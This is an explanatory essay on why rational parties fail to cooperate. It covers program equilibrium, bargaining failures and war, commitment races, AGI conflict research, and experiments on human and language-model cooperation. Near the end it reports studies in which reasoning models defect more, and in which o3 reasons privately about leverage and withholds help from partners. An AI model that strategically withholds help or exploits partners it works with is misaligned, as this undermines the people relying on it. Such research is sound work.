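Defenders of Coase can also object that nobody in Dixit and Olson's example has the right to exclude a free-rider, although the theorem requires well-defined property rights. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) answer with a case in which exclusion is possible. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. Suppose family A refuses to take part, knowing that it can buy access later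 and that the two families will split the gain from this equally. Family B then does best to buy the poor cable and sell A access for 10. B gains 5 overall, and A gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would have got by cooperating. If both families refuse, neither gets a cable. The decision whether to take part is therefore a game of chicken, and the families' rationality can't prevent one of them from staying out.

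This result depends on the rules of negotiation. In the example, a family can make itself deaf to offers but cannot make an offer first, and Ellingsen and Paltseva accept that the second rule is debatable. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they use a different model and find that contracts between two parties are always efficient, but that when three or more parties can choose whether to participate, every equilibrium is inefficient in some situations. In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The groups also fell short of full efficiency, though by less than the theory predicts.

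### Mutual transparency

Gauthier's constrained maximizers needed to see each other's dispositions and to be unable to depart from their own. Computer programs can in principle satisfy both requirements. In *Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) imagines that each player in a one-shot dilemma submits a program, which a computer runs to choose the player's move. He uses John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and text that other programs can read. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

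If both players submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other's program defects, so the deviator gets at most 1. Both submitting it is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, and Tennenholtz calls such an equilibrium a *program equilibrium*. He also proves a kind of folk theorem for games played once. Suitable programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what the others could hold her down to. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since a player can do no better than defect against a program that always defects.

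Cooperation based on matching texts is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one comma will defect against each other. Predicting what the opponent will do seems more sensible, but if each program does this by running the other, neither ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids the endless loop by using proofs. The paper's program FairBot reads its opponent's code and looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system never proves anything false. It is much less obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, because each will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will.

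They do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves the statement "if X has a proof in this system, then X is true", it also proves X.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then X is true". If L had a proof, the system could combine that proof with L to prove X, and we are assuming that if X has a proof, X is true. So if L has a proof, X is true. This is L itself, so the system has proved L, and X follows.

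Now let X be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose that X has a proof. Then each program's cooperation has a proof too, since X includes both.
2. Each program would find the proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. So X would be true.
3. The first two steps use only facts about how the programs work, so the formal system can go through them itself. It therefore proves "if X has a proof, then X is true".
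4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.
5. Since the proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The same argument can't show that the programs defect. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation and defects only when it fails to find one, so no proof would lead it to defect.

FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages. They also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so pass up a payoff of 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits programs that always cooperate. No program of this general kind is best against all others, because for any two that behave differently, someone could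 write a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

### How robust is program equilibrium?

FairBot may search for a proof indefinitely, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, extends Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length. Critch and two colleagues later showed that a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

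Simulation can also work if the programs have a way to stop. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each runs the other in a chain of simulations. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running its opponent, and the others copy that move back up the chain. Someone who submits a program that always defects gets 5 with 1% probability and 1 otherwise, or 1.04 on average, far less than the 3 she would get from cooperation.

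Programs with different designs can cooperate, which matters because rivals are unlikely to choose the same one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) describes simulation-based programs that can support many more outcomes than Oesterheld's. It also proves they can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

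All these results assume that each program can read all of the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each program only a belief, precise or vague, about which program it faces. If the belief carries no information, the players face the ordinary dilemma. In the paper's experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a simulated population in which the more successful programs spread. This suggests that partial inspection is worth having, although the programs in the experiments were far simpler than any government or company.

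Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They pointed out that the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability, and that finding the proofs might take impossibly long. Greater intelligence would help with finding the proofs, but less with exchanging code, because a player has to know that the program she was shown is the one that will run. A captain, for example, can hand over a convincing set of instructions and give his crew a different one.

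### Is inventing such devices part of what intelligence does?

Someone who believes intelligence is enough has a good reply to this. Contracts, courts, inspections and programs that read each other's code exist because people understood what was wrong with the original game and thought of a better one. Intelligence includes finding options, and one option is to change the game. On this view, it is unfair to ask what clever players would do in a fixed dilemma, because they would change it.

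The reply is right about where these devices come from, but intelligent actors can design a device without being able to put it into effect. Two brilliant captains who will meet only once, beyond the reach of any court, can calculate that a fine above 2 would make cooperating the better choice for each of them, but they have nobody to collect it. If they try to create an authority, they face Dixit and Olson's problem of who will take part, and Okada's solution to that problem uses contracts that are already binding.

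This objection can't be entirely right either, because courts and treaties exist, and somebody must have set up the first ones without any to rely on. Repeated contact is the most plausible starting point because it needs no outside authority. People who deal with each other often enough can stop cooperating with anyone who won't help pay for an inspector, and once they have an inspector, they can make agreements that repetition alone wouldn't support. Intelligent people would probably see these steps sooner and carry them out with fewer mistakes.

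Rivals can't rely on punishing defection afterwards if the first serious defection may be the last, since no one could fine a state that had won outright or collect fines after an extinction. A transparent commitment could still work because it takes effect before anyone moves, but only if the rivals can check it. Otherwise, they need to see each other's preparations early enough to respond, which means making h smaller in the repeated game. Better engineers can design better inspections, but also projects that are easier to hide. Inspectors are much more likely to detect a project that needs an enormous plant than one that fits in a basement.

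## Why do informed, rational parties sometimes fail to reach a deal that would benefit both?

Courts and inspectors are useful only once the parties have a deal to enforce. Rational people can fail to reach one even when both know they would gain from it.

Such failures are puzzling because the Coase theorem predicts an efficient deal whenever bargaining and enforcement cost nothing and rights are clear, no matter who holds those rights at the start. Suppose a dye works gains 50 a year by emptying its vats into a stream, which costs a laundry downstream 80. If the laundry has a right to clean water, the dye works would have to pay at least 80 for permission to dump, which is more than it would gain. If the dye works has a right to dump, the laundry can pay it something between 50 and 80 to stop. The stream ends up clean either way, and the law affects only who pays.

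The two owners can reach a deal without sharing any values. They only need to notice that dumping wastes 30 a year that they could divide between them. This is probably the best general argument that intelligence can overcome a conflict of interest, because every inefficient outcome wastes something that clever people could share.

### War as a failed bargain

War is a hard case for this argument because it destroys things the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used a simple model to show why this is puzzling. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100. A would win a war with 60% probability, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A then expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for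 both than fighting.

If A's expected winnings from war are p, and the costs of war to A and B are a and b, the range of acceptable deals runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war. Making A stronger moves the range but doesn't eliminate it, so a country's strength can't by itself explain why it fights. The lack of a world government can't either, without an explanation of how it stops the two sides from choosing a deal within the range.

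Fearon's model assumes that neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles and that the territory can be split at any point. He gives three reasons rational leaders could still fail to reach a deal. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal, or the stakes may be indivisible. He thinks indivisibility rarely matters in practice.

### Private information

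The range of deals acceptable to both sides can seem to disappear if both are optimistic about winning. If A puts its own chance of winning at 60% and B puts its own at 65%, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 55, which add up to more than the 100 available. Some of these disagreements come from wishful thinking or the complexity of war, and greater intelligence should reduce them. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational people with the same information would arrive at the same estimate. Rational leaders who disagree must therefore know different things, and they should realise this. That leaves the question of why they don't simply tell each other what they know.

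Rational parties may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because each also wants good terms for itself. Suppose A knows the odds of winning a war but not how much B minds fighting. If B minds it as much as losing 10, B will let A have up to 70. If B minds it as much as losing 30, B will let A have up to 90. A can safely demand 70. If A demands 90 instead, it will get 90 if B minds fighting the larger amount, and otherwise a war worth 50 to A. Demanding 90 is better for A on average if B is more likely than not to mind the larger amount, so a rational A may knowingly risk war. Asking B wouldn't help, because B would claim to mind fighting only a little, whatever the truth.

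*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The example supports this, because A makes the same demand in either case, and whether war follows depends on a fact about B that A couldn't see.

Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, having predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because asking would have made Germany look like the aggressor. A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops or staking its reputation, because a bluffing state might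 be unwilling to do so. But these signals work by raising the risk of war, and they make it harder to back down.

States may also hide their strengths. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but it had no good way to correct the Russians, because they wouldn't have believed a boast about the quality of its army, and explaining its plan of attack would have helped them to defeat it. Better intelligence-gathering helped to open this gap in expectations rather than close it, since Japan's superior spying gave it a more accurate picture of the coming war than Russia had.

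### Can better negotiating rules get the truth out?

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even the best negotiating procedure can miss deals that would benefit both sides. They considered one seller, one buyer and one object. Each trader knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range of values it might have for the other. If the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no voluntary procedure will produce a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises it.

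The proof covers every possible set of negotiating rules. Under any rules, a mediator could ask both traders for their true values and then play the strategies they would have used themselves. Neither would gain by lying, because the mediator would then play the wrong strategy for them. It is therefore enough to show that no procedure based on honest reports can work.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at an amount equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain from trade would be 1/6. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook section on the result, explains why this isn't enough to make both traders honest. The buyer is tempted to understate his value to pay less. To remove that temptation completely, the procedure has to give him the entire gain from trade. It has to give the seller the same amount, for the same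 reason. Together they would need an average of 1/3, twice what trade produces.

In this case, even the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In a simple game that achieves this, both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 1/4 plus two thirds of her value, and the buyer offers 1/12 plus two thirds of his. If the object is worth 0.40 to her and 0.60 to him, she asks for about 0.52 and he offers about 0.48, so they don't trade.

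A difference of g between the two values has a probability density of 1 − g, so the average gain from the sales that take place is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1. This equals 9/64, or about 84% (27/32) of the full 1/6. The traders miss seven in every sixteen worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

The theorem's result can weaken or fail when its assumptions change. According to the textbook section, the loss per person shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) shows that partners with private values can divide up a business efficiently if none of them owns too large a share. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the original assumption about how people value money and finds that efficient trade is sometimes possible even between two people.

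The theorem also does not carry over directly to the war example, where both sides know that a deal exists. A split of 60 to 40 is better than war for both, whatever B's costs are, but A rejects this split because it expects more from demanding 90.

### Deals that nobody can be trusted to keep

Two countries with no secrets from each other can still go to war. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. A would win 75% of the time if it struck first, but only 45% of the time if B did. Attacking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These add up to 110, so no division of the territory can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking first. With a split of 60 to 40, the decision to attack is a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition doesn't help, because the side that waits may not survive to retaliate.

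Fearon doubts that any war has started in quite this way. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who apparently exaggerated the advantage of attacking, had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks a first-strike advantage makes war more likely mainly by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

He gives more weight to wars that a declining state starts against a rising one. The political scientist Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out when such a war is rational. Suppose that a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, dispute territory that yields 100 a year, and that a war would permanently cut the yield to 80. A has a 30% chance of winning a war today, but from next year its chance will be 60%. If B attacks now, it can expect 70% of 80, or 56 a year. If B waits, it might get the whole 100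 this year. But from next year A could get 60% of 80, or 48 a year, by fighting, so it won't accept less, and B can't keep more than 52. B does better to attack now if its discount factor is above about 0.92, meaning that it values income a year from now at more than about 92% of the same income today.

A would rather avoid this war, which gives it only 24 a year on average. It would promise to take just 40 a year forever and leave B with 60. Both sides would gain if A kept that promise, but both know it will have no reason to do so next year. Powell's general condition for war is that the shift in power is worth more than what peace saves. Here A's fighting strength becomes worth 24 more a year, and peace saves only 20.

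Patience helped the captains cooperate in the repeated dilemma. Here it makes cooperation harder, because a patient B cares more about the years in which A will be strong. Foresight has the same effect, since B would have stayed at peace if it hadn't seen A's rise coming.

A rising state can solve the commitment problem by handing over some of its new strength, but only if that kind of strength can be given away. Fearon suggests that European powers were doing this when they compensated each other for territorial gains. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that Powell's theory is incomplete because it doesn't explain how fighting that stops short of destroying one side could solve the commitment problem and allow peace.

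Powell also argues that explanations based on missing information give a strange account of the Second World War, because they imply that Britain would have satisfied Hitler if it had known exactly what he wanted. Britain actually became more willing to fight as it grew surer of his aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Long civil wars are also hard to blame on missing information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other well.

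Powell treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem. Suppose A and B both want a holy site that neither will share. They could hold a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of winning it. This would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from a war with the same odds. Fearon mentions that mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars between families. But the loser might not accept the result, because it would still have an army and could fight for the site anyway.

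Rulers have a similar problem with their own citizens. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu asks why powerful groups don't choose the policies that make a country richest and then take a share of the gains. He argues that because the state enforces most contracts, nobody can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. A ruler who keeps power can't commit to not seizing the gains later. If he gives up power in exchange for a pension, the citizens can't commit to keep paying it. The fear of losing future cooperation restrains them somewhat, but only if the temptation to break the deal isn't too great. In Acemoglu's model, even a wasteful tax that discourages investment can be part of the best available arrangement, because it keeps output below the level at which the ruler would seize everything.

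*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment on this argument in which groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even if only some players could use them.

### Choosing among good deals

Even if A and B have no secrets and can make any promise binding, they still have to choose between a 51–49 split and a 69–31 split. Both splits are efficient, but A and B disagree about which is better.

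Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose A's leaders stake their careers on getting at least 65, in a way that B can see and they can't undo. B must now choose between 35 and a war worth 30, so it accepts 35. But B could have made the same move first by committing to keep at least 45.

Each side can therefore hold out for its high demand or be flexible. If both are flexible, they settle on 60 to 40.

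| Bargaining over 100 | B is flexible | B holds out for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| A holds out for 65 | 65, 35 | 50, 30 |

This is a game of chicken. The two demands add up to 110, so if both sides hold out, they fight. In one equilibrium, each side holds out with a probability of one half, so A and B go to war a quarter of the time, even though they have complete information and perfect powers of commitment.

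Moving first is an advantage, so each party hurries to bind itself before the other does. Writers on AI call this a *commitment race*. The quickest way to win is to commit before thinking carefully about what the other side wants or may already have done. Skill at prediction can even be a disadvantage. If A knows that B predicts accurately and responds sensibly, A can safely commit to an outrageous demand, because B will foresee it and yield. A stubborn B that paid no attention would be harder to exploit. If both parties understand this, each may try to be the stubborn one.

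### What would remain among very capable agents?

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. The introduction, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives two ways such systems could end up in conflict. There may be no outcome that they all prefer to fighting, for example if one of them values its rival's suffering. Or the systems may become capable of fighting a costly conflict before they are capable of avoiding one.

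Clifton and colleagues argue that agents who would rather avoid conflict may still end up in it because of private information, an inability to commit, or miscoordination, in which they make commitments that clash. Very capable agents might well find ways to prove facts about themselves and make binding commitments, which would solve much of the first two problems. Miscoordination is harder to solve, because agents who are excellent at making commitments can still commit to incompatible demands.

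Proof would solve the earlier problem in which A didn't know B's costs. If B could prove its costs were low, it would do so, and A would ask for only 70. If B offered no proof, A could infer that B's costs were high and ask for 90. B would accept either demand, so there would be no war.

This isn't enough when the information itself is dangerous to reveal, as Japan's plan of attack was. DiGiovanni and Clifton have proposed *conditional disclosure*, which builds on the programs that read each other's code. Each party's program reveals its secret only if the other party's program will use it in an agreed way. Japan's would have revealed the plan only to a Russian program that was certain to use it to revise Russia's offer and not to move troops. They proved a folk theorem that gives conditions under which such programs let the parties reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator. Each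 side has to be able to verify the other's program and be sure that the secret goes nowhere else, and the governments of 1904 could probably have done neither.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *safe Pareto improvements* are a response to clashing demands. Suppose A and B each send an envoy to play the game in the table, but first agree to change the envoys' instructions. The envoys are to bargain exactly as they would have, but if both hold out, they must run a lottery with the same odds as the war instead of fighting. In that case, A expects 60 rather than 50, and B expects 40 rather than 30. Nothing else changes, so both sides can accept the new instructions without having any idea how the envoys will bargain.

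The envoys must treat the lottery as if it were as bad as war. If they valued it at its real worth, holding out would become each envoy's better move, whatever the other did. An A that would previously have got 65 from a flexible B would then end up in a lottery worth 60, so it might refuse the new instructions. A and B must also be able to bind their envoys, check each other's instructions and make the lottery's loser accept the result. And since many substitutes for war would make both sides better off, A and B may start to bargain over which one to use.

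## Do more intelligent people and machines cooperate more?

The theory so far predicts that intelligence will help players who meet repeatedly, make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and hurt players in the traveller's dilemma. Researchers have watched people play such games since 1950, and more recently they have also tested language models (AI systems that read and write text).

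If more intelligent players cooperate more, it could be because they are kinder, in which case they should cooperate more from the first round, even with a stranger they will never meet again. They could also be better at repeated games, giving up a small gain now to keep a partner's cooperation later. In that case, they should come to cooperate more than others as they gain experience, and only if the game is likely to continue. Or they could be better at predicting what their partners will do, which should help whenever the best move depends on the partner's.

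### From one pair of players to many universities

The hundred-round game that Flood and Dresher ran at RAND was lopsided, as the payoffs in Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* show.

| Flood and Dresher's game | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Defecting is dominant for both players, and if they know which round is the last, by backward induction they should defect in all hundred. The players were the economist Armen Alchian and a mathematician, so both could presumably follow that argument. According to the economist Barkley Rosser (Econlib, 2013), the mathematician tried to cooperate first and Alchian was slow to respond, but they settled into cooperation, which broke down just before the end. Rosser adds that John Nash, whose equilibrium the two had ignored, was reportedly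 so upset that he turned away from game theory.

This is a second-hand story about one pair, and we can't tell from it whether less able players would have cooperated less. It does suggest that very able people don't always defect when they should according to the standard theory. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, reported six experiments of this general kind and suggested changes to the theory so that it would apply better to real behaviour.

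In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) collected repeated prisoner's dilemma studies run at many universities between 1959 and 2003, and compared the students' cooperation with their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average. Jones thinks that brighter groups were following the political scientist Robert Axelrod's advice to be patient and perceptive, without being told to.

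The result held up in several statistical checks, but it compares universities rather than individual students. Universities with high scores also tend to have richer students, and perhaps students who expect to meet each other again after the experiment. Either difference could raise cooperation. A university's average score is also a poor guide to the scores of the few dozen students who took part.

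### Sorting players by test score

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) avoided most of these problems by testing the players themselves. They recruited 792 students at the University of Warwick, almost none of whom had studied game theory. On the first day, the students took an intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. Two days later, many of them played in sessions with people who had similar scores, though the researchers didn't tell them this. A session usually lasted 45 minutes, and players met a new partner for each repeated game. In the main version, each game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round (a discount factor of 0.75).

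The game varied by session. The researchers call one game a "battle of the sexes with compromise", but its payoffs are in the order that defines chicken. In the ordinary battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one, like the two friends who want to meet in town.

| Game | Payoffs | Difference between high- and low-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T = 50, R = 48, P = 25, S = 12 | 80–90% cooperation against about 40% |
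| Chicken | T = 52, R = 48, S = 12, P = 10 | High scorers reached mutual cooperation more often |
| Stag hunt | R = 48, T = P = 25, S = 0 | None |
| Battle of the sexes | 48 and 25 if they match, 0 if they don't | None in how often they matched, but high scorers took turns more |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the high and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. As they gained experience, the high scorers' cooperation rate rose to 80–90%, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40%.

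When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of high scorers in which it rose. So the high scorers' cooperation depended on the circumstances. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both versions by the grim trigger formula, which requires only an 8% (2/25) chance of another round. But cooperating first is riskier when the game is likely to be short. Suppose that some partners always defect and the rest cooperate until somebody defects. With a 75% chance of another round, a player does better to join the cooperators if they make up more than about 16% of her partners. With a 50% chance, they have to make up more than about 38%.

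Proto and colleagues think intelligence matters when a player has to resist a temptation. Someone who defects against a cooperating partner immediately gains 2 points in this prisoner's dilemma and 4 in this version of chicken, but earns less in later rounds. In the stag hunt, defecting loses her 23 points immediately, so there is no temptation. The researchers compare giving in to temptation with what psychologists call *goal neglect*, knowing a rule but failing to apply it. In one test of goal neglect, people see pairs of characters and read out any letters on the right, but must switch to the left when a minus sign appears. People with lower intelligence scores more often ignore the sign, even though they can state the rule.

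The players' moves fit this account. Low scorers were more likely than high scorers to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Test scores had a large effect on these slips in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, but no significant effect on the equivalent slips in the other two games. High scorers were, if anything, slightly more reliable at punishing a partner who defected.

High scorers also chose better strategies. Towards the end of the sessions with a 75% chance of another round, 87% of them were using a strategy that earned the most given how the others in their group played. Only 53% of low scorers were, and 44% of low scorers always defected, which earned the least. High scorers decided faster and so played more rounds, but a gap remained when the researchers compared players with equal experience. Part of the gap came from how the rest of the group played. A high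 scorer who always defected would have gained about 12 points a round by switching strategy, but a low scorer would have gained only about 7, because so many others in his group always defected.

When high and low scorers played in the same sessions, cooperation rose among both. Cooperation was about 14% lower in the low-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones, but didn't differ significantly between the high-scoring and mixed sessions. Low scorers apparently benefited from brighter partners, who may have taught them to cooperate by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection.

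Differences in kindness don't explain these results well. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, and they gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The researchers also sorted some players by personality instead of intelligence. Agreeable players cooperated about 10% more in the first round, but most of the difference later disappeared. Conscientious players cooperated less, apparently because conscientiousness includes caution and cooperating first is risky.

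Better prediction is harder to rule out as an explanation. A player who defects after mutual cooperation may have forgotten her plan, or she may wrongly expect her partner to defect next. But wrong expectations would also hurt players in the stag hunt, where the two groups did equally well. The most likely explanation is therefore that high scorers were better at playing repeated games. However, the researchers didn't assign intelligence to the players, so some unmeasured trait that goes with high scores could be partly responsible.

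The same researchers later worked with Marco Lambrecht to study what happens when players learn how intelligent their partners are. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* found that this information reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted partners less when they knew those partners were less able. In a battle of the sexes with fairly equal payoffs, high scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred, and coordination suffered. If low scorers do make mistakes more often, the high scorers' mistrust was partly accurate, so predicting people better can lead to less cooperation with them.

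### Games that people play once

Players in a one-round game don't have the reason to cooperate that helped the high scorers. People still cooperate in about 37% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to research cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

Some of the best evidence on intelligence in such games comes from a 2009 study of trainee truck drivers by Stephen Burks and his colleagues. In their trust game, one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. A selfish second player would keep everything, so a first player who expected this would send nothing. Jones points out, however, that trainees with higher intelligence scores sent more. Proto and colleagues report that, as second players, these trainees also returned more to people who had been generous and less to people who hadn't.

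The first players may have sent money simply because they correctly predicted that strangers tend to return it. Prediction can't explain why the second players sent money back, because they already knew what the first player had done and had nothing further to gain from him. They seem to have valued reciprocity, or to have followed a habit that serves people well in ordinary life, where they usually meet again. In either case, they gave less to first players who had been mean.

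Reasoning skill can also reduce cooperation. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a shared prize grow. By backward induction, the first player should end it immediately. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found in 2009 that people who were better at backward induction ended the game earlier, and so gave up more of what the pair could have won. In other experiments, people who decided quickly gave more to a group project than people who took their time. David Rand and his colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish, but other researchers dispute this.

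### Language models that reason before they answer

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because some come in versions that reason in writing before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models from four companies play a one-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times each.

| Company | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
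|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | o1: 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96% | Flash Thinking: 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Same model with extended thinking: 96% |

The reasoning versions cooperated less in every case, but the size of the drop varied widely. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's pairs are also separate models, which may differ in more than reasoning. To avoid this problem, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason step by step through a similar game, in which players contribute to a shared pot. Its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with fifteen steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A self-interested player should defect in a one-round dilemma, so the steps may have changed the model's goal as well as improved its reasoning.

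Reasoning models also did badly when the game was repeated. After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players had an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. This wasn't a fair test of skill at repeated games, though, because the players were told only that future interactions were uncertain.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a history of earlier rounds and a way to enforce cooperation. In each of fifteen rounds, seven players each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. They could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the researchers adapted. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. But the contribution of another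 reasoning model, o3-mini, rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, even though its average payoff fell.

Newer reasoning models adjust how much they cooperate to their partner's strategy, much as good players of repeated games do. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. They responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did.

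*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on stories about high-stakes risks, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played against a copy of itself. Across the 1,535 scenarios in the revised version, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. The average was 47% in the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, 57% in the stag hunt, 77% in chicken and 80% in pure coordination.

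More capable models weren't consistently better at cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies of Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the stag hunt, the small Qwen3 8B reached the best outcome 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 31%. When the researchers showed the models only the payoffs, without a story, they defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Many models that cooperate in a story can therefore find the selfish answer, which suggests that models differ more in disposition than in skill. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* likewise found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

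Cobben and colleagues also described additional arrangements to the models. A trusted mediator raised the rate of good outcomes by 31 percentage points, but contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6% to 38%, because many models that expected the other side to swerve drove straight on.

Models can fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by helping. The experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) involved no market, but OpenAI's o3 wrote about leverage, bargaining positions and negotiating 373 times in its private reasoning. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld help on purpose, but it did badly because it wasn't good enough at the task.

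### Extrapolating to far more capable actors

Extrapolating these results to actors far more intelligent than any of the players would be risky. Warwick's high scorers did well largely because they made fewer mistakes, and at 80–90% cooperation they had few left to correct. The trend could even reverse in a game with a known last round. Alchian and his partner stopped cooperating only near the end, but players who expected each other to apply backward induction all the way to the first round might never have cooperated at all.

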